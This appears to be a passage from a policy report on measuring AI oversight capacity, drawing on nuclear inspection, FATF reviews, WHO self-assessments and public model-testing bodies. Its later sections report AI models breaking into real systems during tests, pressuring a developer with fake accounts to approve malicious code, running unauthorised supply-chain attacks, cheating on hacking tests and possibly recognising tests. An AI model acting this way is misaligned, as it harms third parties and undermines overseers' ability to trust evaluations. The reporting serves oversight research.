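A state can raise *τ* by admitting inspectors, but this may weaken its position in a conflict. If the access needed to reassure one side would leave the other too exposed, no level of inspection can satisfy both.

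Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in three periods that together account for almost 40% of the world's arming over the past two centuries:

- After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it feared that the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Other governments were never fully convinced that it had ended its weapons programmes, which contributed to the 2003 war.
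- Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might reveal its military weaknesses, while France would not accept broad limits without them. The most successful agreement covered large warships, which spies could count without anyone's permission.
- During the Cold War, the superpowers mostly limited weapons that each could monitor by itself. They agreed to inspections in the few cases where these would reveal little else.

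Iraq's behaviour shows why obstruction should not be treated as proof of guilt. A similar dispute is under way over Iran, which told the IAEA in November 2026 that talks on monitoring could not proceed while it was under threat of attack, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). Iran may have other motives for keeping inspectors out, and its explanation does not help them account for its uranium.

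Politics can also change how severe the trade-off is. According to its New Books Network page, Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), argues that uncertainty from events such as a leadership change can make arms control possible between adversaries.

### What carries over to AI

AI regulators could use the nuclear standard to make their claims testable. The claim that an authority "oversees frontier developers" is too vague to check. The authority could instead claim a 90% chance of learning within 30 days that a developer has trained a model above a stated size without declaring it.

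One way to test this claim would be to have a developer conceal such a training run and see whether the authority's staff notice. Estimating the detection probability precisely would take many trials. If the staff noticed nine of ten concealed runs, the true probability could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to almost 100%.

The sampling formula also works for anything that inspectors can list and check, including documents. If a developer has 500 records of safety tests and has falsified five, a regulator needs to check 185 of them for a 90% chance of finding at least one falsified record. If a single falsified record could hide a dangerous ability, the regulator needs to check 450 for the same chance of finding it. It may then be easier to check them all, or to repeat the most important tests independently. Neither method would reveal a test that the developer left off the list, which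 is the problem inspectors had in Iraq.

Nuclear accounting is harder to apply to AI because it relies on material being in only one place at a time. If 8 kg of plutonium leaves a store, the store is 8 kg short. Someone who steals a model by copying its weights leaves the original intact, so counting the developer's copies would not reveal the theft. Finding and destroying one illegal copy also gives little assurance that there are no others. Chips are more like nuclear material, which is why many proposals for verifying AI agreements focus on chips and the data centres that house them.

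AI also has no agreed significant quantity. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophe by the number of people harmed or the cost of the damage, but an inspector cannot count either before it happens. The computing power used in training is easier to measure, but as training methods improve, developers need less of it to build an equally capable model. Eight kilograms of plutonium, by contrast, is as dangerous as it was in 1970. If the computing power needed for a given ability halved every year, a threshold of 10²⁶ operations would have to fall to about 1.25 × 10²⁵ after three years to catch the same models. Any threshold therefore needs a date and a schedule for revising it.

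The time limit is just as uncertain. The IAEA can estimate how long it takes to turn spent fuel into bomb parts, but there is no agreed estimate of how long it takes for a newly trained model to become a serious danger. That time could depend on whether the developer gives the model internet access, whether somebody steals it, or whether it escapes its test environment. A regulator may need several time limits, with the shortest for models that are already running with few safeguards.

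AI's many civilian uses make the trade-off between transparency and security harder to manage. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, note that states want to limit military uses of a technology without giving up its valuable civilian uses. Plutonium metal in an undeclared building is strong evidence of a weapons programme, but a large data centre could be training a model for cyberattacks or running a customer service chatbot. Inspectors may have to examine its software or records to find out which, and that access could expose model weights, customers' data and military work.

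Rival governments are unlikely to grant each other such access freely. A regulator inspecting companies in its own country has less of this problem, because it is not their military opponent and the law can require it to protect their secrets. National authorities may therefore achieve a higher detection probability than an international inspectorate, but other countries would then need a way to check that those authorities were doing their job.

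## Rating results apart from rules

Governments already check each other's regulators in the fight against money laundering (disguising money that comes from crime). The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets standards that more than 200 countries and territories have committed to follow. Experts from several governments review each country and give it two sets of grades. One set covers technical compliance, or whether the country has the laws and bodies the standards require. The other covers effectiveness, or whether those laws and bodies achieve their purpose. A review of AI regulators could use the same division.

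### Two sets of grades

The technical grades cover 40 recommendations, such as making money laundering a crime and giving supervisors enough power over banks. The effectiveness grades cover 11 outcomes, such as prosecuting offenders and confiscating their profits. The *Report on the State of Effectiveness and Compliance with the FATF Standards* (FATF, 2022) describes four levels for each type of grade.

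| Technical compliance | Effectiveness |
|---|---|
| Compliant: no shortcomings | High: minor improvements needed |
| Largely compliant: minor shortcomings | Substantial: moderate improvements needed |
| Partially compliant: moderate shortcomings | Moderate: major improvements needed |
| Non-compliant: major shortcomings | Low: fundamental improvements needed |

FATF treats the top two levels in each column as satisfactory. "Moderate" is the second-lowest grade and means that the country needs major improvements.

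Before the assessors visit, the country sends them information about all 11 outcomes, according to FATF's *More about mutual evaluations*. Under FATF's *Handout 5th Round Methodology*, the country bears the burden of proving that its measures work. The assessors start with the country's own analysis of its risks, but under the methodology that FATF (2022) adopted, they should not accept it uncritically and should consult other reliable sources. They also classify each part of the financial sector as highly, moderately or less important, so that a failure in a large and risky part counts for more.

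### Supervision in Belgium

The third outcome is closest to the oversight of AI developers. It requires supervisors to make sure banks, cryptocurrency businesses and other financial firms follow the rules, and the firms to take precautions and report suspicious transactions.

In *Belgium's measures to counter money laundering, terrorist financing and proliferation financing* (2025), FATF graded Belgium's legal basis "compliant", the top grade, for its regulation of financial institutions, its supervisors' powers and the sanctions available to them. But it graded the outcome only "moderate". The report's findings indicate what evidence the assessors considered.

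| What the assessors looked at | What they found |
|---|---|
| Control over who may enter the market | Effective at the main supervisors, but they detect little illegal activity |
| Understanding of risk | Generally satisfactory, and supervisors generally adapt their work to it |
| Use of sanctions | Very limited, and supervisors publish almost no decisions or publish them without names |
| Gaps in supervision | No authority licenses or supervises cryptocurrency businesses, a very high-risk sector |

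The technical grades reflect that supervisors are allowed to punish firms, while the outcome grade takes into account that they rarely do. The two sets of grades still overlap, since the lack of a cryptocurrency supervisor also helps explain why Belgium was rated "non-compliant" with the recommendation on new technologies.

Belgium was compliant or largely compliant with 33 of the 40 recommendations, but its effectiveness was only "moderate" on 9 of the 11 outcomes and "substantial" on the other two. Ten years earlier, FATF's *Belgium's measures to combat money laundering and terrorist financing* (2015) rated four outcomes "substantial". FATF has since revised its method to put more emphasis on major risks, so the same performance might now earn a lower grade, and the drop doesn't prove that Belgium got worse.

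A grade can also reflect poor evidence rather than poor results. On international cooperation, Belgium lacked complete figures from its prosecutors' offices, so it could not show that it cooperated systematically whenever it should, and it was graded "moderate". Making the country prove its case gives it a reason to keep records, but readers cannot tell from the grade alone how much of the problem was missing data. An AI review should report results and the quality of the evidence separately.

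### The gap between laws and results

FATF's 2022 report covers 120 jurisdictions, some of them members of FATF itself and the others members only of its regional partner bodies.

| | Satisfactory technical grades | Satisfactory effectiveness grades |
|---|---|---|
| FATF members | 85% | 43% |
| Other jurisdictions | 73% | 14% |
| All 120 | 76% | 21% |

The chart presents these figures as averages, so the average jurisdiction had satisfactory grades for about 30 of the 40 recommendations and between two and three of the 11 outcomes. The report's summary instead says that 76% of countries have satisfactorily implemented the recommendations. That would be a much stronger claim, and if it meant all 40 recommendations, even Belgium, with 33, would not qualify.

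Part of the gap also comes from timing. FATF raised countries' technical grades when they improved their laws after a review, but the effectiveness grades are from the original reviews. For the recommendation on assessing risk, these updates raised the share of satisfactory grades from 51% to 75%. Other recommendations may have changed less, but the gap at the time of the reviews must have been smaller than 55 percentage points.

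The gap between rules and results was still large in areas where the report gives more detail. Of the jurisdictions, 52% had adequate laws for finding out who really owns a company, but only 9% were effective at it. Only 10% supervised firms effectively.

By 26 May 2026, FATF (2026) had published grades for seven countries under its new method. Across the seven, 93% of technical grades and 56% of effectiveness grades were in the top two levels. These countries are not a representative sample, so the smaller gap between the two does not show that countries worldwide have improved.

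| Country | Satisfactory technical grades, out of 40 | Satisfactory effectiveness grades, out of 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | 40 | 6 |
| Austria | 39 | 3 |
| Latvia | 39 | 10 |
| Singapore | 38 | 7 |
| Italy | 36 | 8 |
| Serbia | 36 | 7 |
| Belgium | 33 | 2 |

Austria and Latvia had the same number of satisfactory technical grades, but Latvia had more than three times as many satisfactory effectiveness grades. The correlation between the two sets of grades is 0.39 with Belgium and −0.26 without it, so seven countries are too few to show whether better laws go with better results. Even so, the results show that researchers cannot infer one grade from the other.

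### Objections to the effectiveness grades

Effectiveness grades depend heavily on judgement. *Are Higher Suspicious Transaction Report Volumes Associated with More Future Money-Laundering Convictions?* (2025) reviews the main criticisms, among them the 2018 objection by Levi and colleagues that evaluations, including FATF's, rely mostly on rhetorical arguments and narrative judgements because reliable data are lacking.

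FATF's answer is to make assessors explain themselves. They must state which circumstances they took into account, why, and where their information came from. Readers can then dispute the reasoning, but they still don't know whether another team would have given the same grades. To find out, two teams would have to grade the same evidence independently. Suppose that each team gives nine "moderate" and two "substantial" grades, and that they agree on nine of the 11 outcomes. That is 82% agreement, but teams handing out the same grades at random would agree on about 70%. A common measure of reliability, Cohen's kappa, allows for this:

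*kappa* = (*observed agreement* − *chance agreement*) ÷ (1 − *chance agreement*)

Agreement corrected for chance is about 0.39 here, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Two teams can agree on most grades and still be rather unreliable, because some of that agreement would happen by chance.

A more basic criticism is that the system may achieve little even when countries do well in reviews. Pol, another critic the study cites, estimates that authorities seize less than 0.1% of criminal proceeds and complains that they pay too much attention to activity, such as the number of suspicious transactions that banks report. The second complaint applies less to FATF's grades, since the outcomes it grades include prosecutions and confiscations. But the grades do not measure how much money laundering a country has prevented.

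The reviews also take a lot of work. FATF spent three weeks assessing Belgium and produced a 309-page report, according to *FATF Gives Belgium Mixed Review* (2025), an article on MoneyLaundering.com. FATF plans to complete the current round in six years, while earlier rounds took ten on average (FATF, *The 2022 and 2013 Methodologies for Assessing Technical Compliance*). Covering some 200 jurisdictions in six years would take more than 30 reviews a year. Reviews of AI oversight could start with far fewer countries, because nearly all frontier developers are in the United States or China.

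Politics can affect the grades. The assessors work for governments that will also face review, so they may hesitate to grade harshly, or may grade a rival harshly. Countries also have a reason to contest bad grades, which have consequences. Under the criteria in the 2022 report, FATF could start monitoring a country with low or moderate grades on at least nine outcomes, including at least two low grades. Belgium's nine "moderate" grades would not have met that test, but they would have if two of them had been "low". By 2022 FATF had publicly identified more than 80 jurisdictions with serious weaknesses.

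FATF (2022) has since revised its procedures so that its lists target the countries that pose the greatest risk to the financial system. It also follows up on specific actions, and has given Belgium three years to complete the actions on its own list. These changes address some of the criticism, but not the assessors' conflicts of interest. Global Coalition's *Effectiveness Expert Working Group* reports that a group of outside experts, led by a former chair of Moneyval, FATF's partner body at the Council of Europe, made 20 recommendations for improving the reviews. Among other things, the group asked whether assessors take enough account of the scale of the threat.

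Reviews also encourage last-minute work. In a sample of 59 countries, nearly two-thirds had completed their risk assessments in the year before the assessors arrived. Some may have done so only to meet the requirement, as FATF itself complains that many countries do. But for more than half of the countries it was the first such assessment, and some might never have done one without the review.

### When countries grade themselves

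Self-assessment is cheaper, and the World Health Organization (WHO) has tried it alongside outside review. Under the International Health Regulations, 196 states must grade their own ability to detect and respond to outbreaks and report the results every year. States can also volunteer for an outside review, the Joint External Evaluation, usually every four or five years.

*Improving global health security through implementation of the National Action Plan for Health Security in Sierra Leone* describes how the country's officials agree on their self-assessment in a workshop lasting two or three days. Small groups discuss each indicator and its evidence, then propose scores for everyone to approve. *Governing and Measuring Health Security* reports that foreign experts fill in a standard template for the outside evaluation. Ministries hold their own consultations first, so even the outside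 evaluation depends partly on what the government tells the experts.

In *Estimating global public health security preparedness capacity*, Bishowkarma, Bell and colleagues (2026) compared states' self-assessments with assessments by outside experts. They found 108 cases, from 93 states, in which a state completed both in the same year between 2016 and 2023. WHO experts matched indicators that measured the same thing, which gave 1,445 pairs of scores. Both assessments use five levels, which the researchers multiplied by 20 to get a scale up to 100. On average, states scored themselves 13.2 points higher than the outside experts did, or about two-thirds of a level.

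| Period | Outside evaluations | Average excess of self-scores |
|---|---|---|
| January 2016 to January 2018 | 52 | 20 points |
| February 2018 to December 2020 | 31 | 8 points |
| July 2022 to December 2023 | 22 | 6 points |

Because of the pandemic, only three evaluations took place between the last two periods. Ratings by officials and outside experts differed by more than 20 points for early-warning surveillance, emergency response and infection control. The researchers suggest that officials may be satisfied that a capacity exists, while outside experts want to see it function. This is much like the difference between technical compliance and effectiveness.

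Better definitions probably explain much of the improvement. The first self-assessment questionnaire did not use the five levels, so some of the original 20-point gap came from the form and not from states overrating themselves. In the latest period, 25 of 28 indicators showed no statistically significant difference, but with only 22 evaluations, a real difference could easily go undetected. All the researchers work for WHO, which runs both assessments.

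States that expect an outside evaluation in the same year may also score themselves more carefully. If so, the gap would be wider among states that nobody checks. The outside score is imperfect too. Bishowkarma and colleagues acknowledge that there is no gold standard for measuring preparedness, and that results depend on who is on the team.

An organisation that could afford only a few outside reviews could use them to estimate how much countries overrate themselves on average, then subtract that amount from the other countries' self-scores. This would work for average scores but not for individual countries. If one country overrates itself by 20 points and another underrates itself by 8, the average excess is 6. Subtracting 6 from both scores leaves the first country 14 points too high and the second 14 points too low.

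### Twenty-four countries' readiness for frontier AI

The nearest equivalent for AI is the survey of 24 countries that the World Internet Conference published in November 2026. Thirteen of the countries are high-income, eight are upper-middle-income, and three (Egypt, Ethiopia and India) are poorer. The survey has six dimensions, which cover:

- laws, regulators, resources and standards
- safety research and the testing of models
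- disclosure, incident reporting and independent checks
- watching for risks and dealing with incidents
- responsibility for AI agents, open models and supply chains
- international cooperation, training and public participation

These contain 22 indicators, which rest on 130 yes-or-no facts. For each indicator, a country receives a tier of S (the highest), A, B, C or D. The survey does not combine the tiers into a total score or rank the countries, which avoids the problems of averaging. It calls arrangements "relatively stable" if they reach tier S or A.

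High-income countries did better overall. The other two groups performed similarly, though three countries are too few to show much about poorer countries in general. The differences between indicators are more informative, but they have to be interpreted alongside the rules for reaching tier A.

| Indicator | Share of countries in tier S or A | Action that tier A requires |
|---|---|---|
| Setting and updating standards | About two-thirds | None beyond standards work |
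| Monitoring risks | About two-thirds | A risk report, plus regular publication or warnings |
| Laws and policies | More than half | An investigation, regulatory meeting or decision about a specific product |
| Safety research | Nearly half | A published national report |
| Independent verification | More than 40% | None, if the rules provide for assessment and continuing supervision |
| Incident response and recovery | About 40% | An exercise or a real incident handled |
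| Red teaming and safety evaluation | Fewer than 40% | Published test results |
| Controls on AI agents | About a third | A warning, investigation or correction for a specific product |
| Cross-border warnings and exercises | Fewer than 30% | A multinational exercise |
| Incident reporting | About a quarter | A published case |
| Control over deployment | About a fifth | A suspension, withdrawal or restriction |

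A country can reach tier A for standards by adopting an international standard word for word, sitting on the international committee for AI standards and publishing a work plan. For control over deployment, an authority must have stopped or restricted something since the start of 2024. The lowest shares are all for indicators that require practical action. Countries may be weaker in those areas, but the test is also harder, and the survey cannot separate the two effects.

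#### Incident reporting, tier by tier

The incident reporting rating is based on six facts. Four concern arrangements: an official channel, a legal duty to report, coverage of near misses, and a procedure for sharing information. The other two concern use: official records of specific incidents that authorities have received or handled, and official responses to incidents listed in public databases.

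The tiers work as follows:

- Tier S requires a channel, a duty, a sharing procedure and a published record, plus either coverage of near misses or a response to a listed incident.
- Tier A requires a channel, a duty and a published record.
- Tier B requires a channel, a duty or a sharing procedure. A country with none of these can still qualify if it has both kinds of evidence of use.
- Tier C requires one kind of evidence of use.
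- Tier D is for everyone else.

The five countries below are invented, and none of them covers near misses or has a sharing procedure.

| | Country 1 | Country 2 | Country 3 | Country 4 | Country 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official channel | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Legal duty | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Published record of a case | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Response to a listed incident | No | Yes | No | No | No |
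| **Tier** | **B** | **B** | **B** | **C** | **A** |
| Arrangements, out of 4 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Evidence of use, out of 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Country 1 has a channel and a legal duty but no published cases. Country 2 has handled cases but has neither a channel nor a legal duty. Both are in tier B, although Country 1 may need to start using its powers and Country 2 needs a law. Country 3 might have only an unused online form, yet it ranks above Country 4, whose officials have dealt with an incident. One published case would move Country 1 to tier A, and more cases would not change its rating further.

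The last two rows apply FATF's approach to the same facts. They score arrangements and use separately, so Countries 1 and 2 no longer look alike. Anyone with the survey's underlying yes-or-no findings could produce both scores for all 24 countries without new research.

The survey can count state laws, so California's reporting channel and legal duty count for the United States. California's first summary of reports is not due until 2027, so the state's evidence alone would put the United States in tier B. Cases that other American agencies have published could raise it to tier A.

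#### Public evidence, company documents and the choice of assessors

The survey uses only public information. A "no" means the researchers found no evidence in the sources they searched, and they warn that the arrangement may exist anyway. A country that handles incidents well but confidentially could therefore land in the same tier as one that does nothing. Marking these answers "not found" and reporting the number for each country would help readers distinguish secrecy from inaction. Desk research cannot replace FATF's visits, during which assessors can ask officials for evidence.

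The survey also credits countries with work by their companies. This fits its aim of assessing a whole country's preparedness, but it makes some tiers a poor guide to what public authorities can do. For red teaming and safety evaluation, a country can reach tier A if domestic institutions have published adversarial tests of a model and evaluations of a complete system or agent. The sources for this indicator include companies' own safety reports, so a country that hosts a major developer could apparently reach tier A even if its government had never tested a model. Anyone measuring oversight capacity should count only the facts about public authorities and list the companies' work separately.

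EU law creates a similar difficulty. The survey counts EU regulations for France, Germany and Italy, the three EU members in the sample, but those regulations don't show whether the national governments have their own experts.

Some authors come from countries the survey assesses. The three co-leads work at two Chinese institutions and the University of Cambridge, and everyone in the writing group works for a Chinese institution or the World Internet Conference itself, which is based in Beijing. Contributors include staff of Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei, whose published documents could count towards China's tiers. There is no sign that anyone altered a result. The detailed tier rules leave less room for favouritism than FATF's broad grades, but someone still has to decide whether a document meets each condition. The WHO evaluations reduce this risk by using experts from other countries.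 The survey could do the same, and could publish the document, date and web address its researchers recorded for each finding so that others could check the findings.

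## Measuring the ability to evaluate advanced models

Somebody has to test a model before an authority can judge how dangerous it is. If only the developer tests it, the authority has to take the results on trust. Most of the 24 countries that the World Internet Conference rated were weaker in technical evaluation than in institutions, but such a rating does not show what a country lacks. To find that out, an assessor should record four things separately about each public testing body.

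| What to record | What it shows | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Resources: technical staff, budget, compute | Whether the body could run serious tests | The money may pay for grants or policy work, and skilled staff may have nothing to test |
| Access: which models, how early, how deep | What the staff are able to examine | Companies can withdraw voluntary access, or exclude models they use only internally |
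| Output: published tests, faults found | That staff are doing the work | A long list may consist of shallow tests, and confidential work does not appear on it |
| Consequence: a release delayed or changed | That findings affect what developers do | The company may have planned the change anyway, and a safe model needs no change |

### Public testing bodies compared

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is the best-documented body. It reports more than 100 technical staff, £66 million in annual funding and priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of compute. The compute figure covers national programmes that other researchers also use, so it doesn't measure AISI's own spending. AISI also funds outside research, and in February 2026 it announced grants to 60 projects from a £27 million fund it runs with partners. By December 2025, it had tested more than 30 advanced models, but that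 total counts a quick check and a long investigation equally.

Its American counterpart, formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) describes it as "tiny" and reports that it has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. In June a House committee advanced a bill to establish the centre in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

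The centre is an independent division of the Commerce Department, but its officials now report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior officials there. Closer ties to the White House could give the centre's findings more influence over companies but make it harder to publish findings that embarrass the government. An assessor who recorded only the centre's resources would miss both effects.

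| Body | Resources | Access and output |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | 100+ technical staff, £66 million a year | Tests some models before release and publishes regularly |
| US centre (CAISSI) | "Tiny", no permanent leader | The terms of its voluntary testing framework were not public in September 2026, and it has stopped publishing research |
| EU AI Office | More than 125 staff in 2025, for all its work | EU law lets it evaluate general-purpose models; testing output: – |
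| China AI Safety and Development Association | A network of existing institutions, founded in 2025; own staff and budget: – | – |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50 million over five years from 2024 | Takes part in the international network; access to unreleased models: – |

A dash marks a gap in the comparison, not information that the body keeps secret. The White House, however, had not released the American framework a month after completing it in August, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported, so outsiders could not check how early companies had agreed to hand over their models.

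The staff figures are not comparable either. The EU AI Office's total includes lawyers and policy specialists, while AISI's covers only technical staff. The combined staff of the Chinese association's members would be a large number, but it would include many people who never test a frontier model. A fair comparison would count only the people who design, run or interpret such tests, in full-time equivalents.

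### How much time and access a test needs

METR, an American non-profit organisation that tests frontier models, describes its access in more detail than most public bodies do. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before Anthropic released it. The model did so well that the tasks could not establish an upper limit on its abilities. METR judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but wanted more time, tests and information from Anthropic to be confident.

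METR (2026) had ten working days of access to Claude Mythos 5.1 and could read the model's reasoning. Anthropic also supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and let METR interview an employee. METR (2026) also had ten working days with Claude Opus 5.5, but did not assess whether the model was aligned or whether Anthropic had complied with its own risk thresholds. The fact that METR tested Opus 5.5 before release therefore does not mean that it found the model safe. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summaries of both evaluations, though METR approved the final text.

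The compute budget matters as well as the number of days. AISI found that letting AI agents use more compute during a test changes both their measured ability and how fast the frontier seems to advance. Its briefing warned that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). Repeated attempts are one reason. If a model succeeds at a break-in with probability *p* each time it tries, the chance that testers see at least one success in *k* independent attempts is

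1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If *p* is 5%, ten attempts have a 40% chance of revealing the ability, and 50 attempts have a 92% chance. A body that can pay for only ten attempts will usually report that the model lacks the ability, while an attacker can keep trying.

Tests before release also miss risks that appear only once companies and agencies are using a system, according to GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*. Some models are never released to the public. Anthropic has disclosed an internal model, Model 2, that it does not plan to release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. An assessor should therefore ask separately about internal use. METR ran a pilot study of internal use at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).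 In July, AISI published early lessons from trying to defeat the systems that frontier companies use to monitor their AI agents, so at least one public body has had some internal access.

### Faults found and changes made

Published findings are better evidence of the ability to evaluate advanced models than the number of tests. In September 2026, for example, AISI reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that others rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models. This shows that AISI's staff can find dangerous behaviour, but not whether OpenAI knew of the result before releasing the model or changed anything because of it.

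Outside scrutiny can have effects that don't show up in a count of its findings. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts, or records of its models' work, and found three cases of Claude breaking into real systems during tests. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, Anthropic staff found a fourth case in a set that the search had missed, according to the company's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Anthropic found the fourth break-in itself, but might not have done so if it hadn't had to prepare evidence for METR.

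Testing can also cause harm. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes an AISI test in which Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. AISI disclosed the incident and tightened the security of its tests. Assessors should record such accidents and compare them with how much risky testing each body does, because a body that does no testing will have no accidents to report.

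### What METR's judgement of Anthropic depended on

METR is private, so its work does not count towards the capacity of any public authority. Its October 2026 review of Anthropic is still a useful case, because a government reviewer would face the same problems.

In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", The Next Web reported. A model is misaligned if it pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports the estimate with eight claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that safeguards would probably prevent several kinds of catastrophic harm. One limitation it lists is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

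In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's reviewers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

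Outside reviewers' reasons matter because they affect how long the verdict will hold. Risk may stay low as models improve if it is low because safeguards work, but the next model could change the verdict if risk is low only because current models aren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. A database that recorded only whether an outside reviewer agreed would omit the most important part of the review.

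The reviewers also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, and these led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Withheld cases can greatly change such a judgement. For example, if a company publishes 20 cases in which its monitors caught bad behaviour and withholds ten in which they did not, the detection rate is 100% in the public record but 67% in the full record. The company may have good security reasons for withholding the ten, but outsiders who rely on the public record will still be too optimistic.

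Jurkovic and colleagues had limited access themselves. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the text but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments.

METR has since gained deeper access. According to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026), Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR staff would have almost the same access to its internal systems as its own risk assessment team, and that the company could not veto publication of their risk analysis. The first results came out in November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already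 crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help competitors.

Deeper access therefore left the public with less evidence it could check. In May, by contrast, METR (2026) published specific criticisms of an earlier risk report. For example, Anthropic had based part of its case on a small staff survey and counted a missing answer as negative. METR accepted the report's conclusion only because of other evidence.

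Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that evidence about the risk of losing control of AI should be public and not rest on experts' private judgement, because nobody yet has settled methods for measuring that risk. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects to the reviewers. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, though its willingness to criticise Anthropic in public is some evidence of independent judgement. Anthropic can also end its arrangement with METR whenever it likes, so a public body with a legal right to the evidence would be in a stronger position.

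For any outside review, an assessor should note what the reviewers saw, who could cut text from the review, and how much of the reasoning the public can check, because none of these can substitute for the others.

### Several laboratories, one model

In July 2025, AISI described a joint test of AI agents by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, covering leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. Chemists use the same principle when several laboratories analyse the same sample to learn how much their results depend on who does the work.

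Suppose that four teams each run one model on 200 hacking tasks, and it succeeds on 30%, 34%, 46% and 50% of them. The average is 40%, and the standard deviation of the four results is about 9.5 percentage points. If the teams had worked in exactly the same way and only luck differed, the standard deviation would be about

√(0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 200) = 3.5 points

Luck is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference. To look for the cause, the teams can first all grade the same transcripts. If their grades differ, part of the difference comes from how they define success. They can then rerun the tasks with the same instructions, tools and compute budget. If the results now differ by only three or four points, the original gap came from how well each team drew out the model's abilities.

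An authority worried about dangerous abilities should not simply use the average of 40%. The 50% result may show what the model can do when skilled testers use it, and the 30% result may reflect poor tools. But a high score can be false. AISI found that models cheated in all of its tests of hacking ability, so testers need to check how a model succeeded before they accept the score. Teams can also agree closely and be wrong, because those that use the same software can all make the same mistake.

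Two teams can also agree about what a model did and disagree about why. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model they tested, and that newer models behaved better. They disagreed on whether the newer models had been better trained or had detected that they were being tested. If the models had detected the tests, their good behaviour is weak evidence of how they would behave elsewhere, and more tests of the same kind would not settle the question.

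### Whether small states can rely on others

Few countries could afford an institute like Britain's AISI. Canada's institute has a budget of about C$10 million a year, roughly a twelfth of AISI's. But smaller countries can use much of AISI's work, since it publishes its testing software, many ready-made tests and guidance on the engineering behind them.

They can also test open-weight models (those with published weights) without a company's permission. AISI found that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Testing such models could help a small state prepare for abilities that are about to become widely available, but it would not show how dangerous the newest closed models are.

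To evaluate unreleased models, a small country would need a partner with access to them. Britain has an agreement with the Australian institute to share research and good practice, and another agreement with Germany, but an agreement to share research does not guarantee a confidential warning about an unreleased model. The partner may also become less useful, as the American centre did for outsiders when it stopped publishing. And a foreign institute has little reason to test how a model behaves in a small country's languages or with its power grid.

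Sharing expertise can therefore save a country much of the cost of developing tests, but the country still needs staff who can judge whether somebody else's results apply at home. An assessor could check that ability by giving officials an evaluation report with ten known flaws and counting how many they find. The assessor should also record whether the country has a written right to its partners' results, how quickly the partners must deliver them, and how many partners it has.

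### The share of models tested before release

A simple indicator of public testing capacity is

*share tested* = (frontier models that a public body tested before release) ÷ (frontier models released)

Stricter versions count a model only if the body also had adequate time and reported a result. If the record is incomplete, the assessor should calculate each share twice, counting every unknown as a "no" for the lower bound and as a "yes" for the upper bound.

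The example below covers eleven models released between November 2025 and October 2026 that appear in AISI or METR publications. It classifies them using only the titles and summaries on AISI's publications list.

| Models | Public body has published findings | Tested before release |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Mythos 5, GPT-5.5, GPT-6 Astra | Yes | Not stated |
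| DeepSeek V4-Pro, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 | Yes | Not stated |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Mythos 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5 | None listed | Unknown |

AISI states that it tested a pre-release version of Opus 4.5, but the list does not give the length of any test, so the bounds are very wide.

| Indicator | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Tested before release | 1 of 11 (9%) | 11 of 11 (100%) |
| Also has a published result | 1 of 11 (9%) | 8 of 11 (73%) |
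| Also had adequate time | 0 of 11 (0%) | 8 of 11 (73%) |

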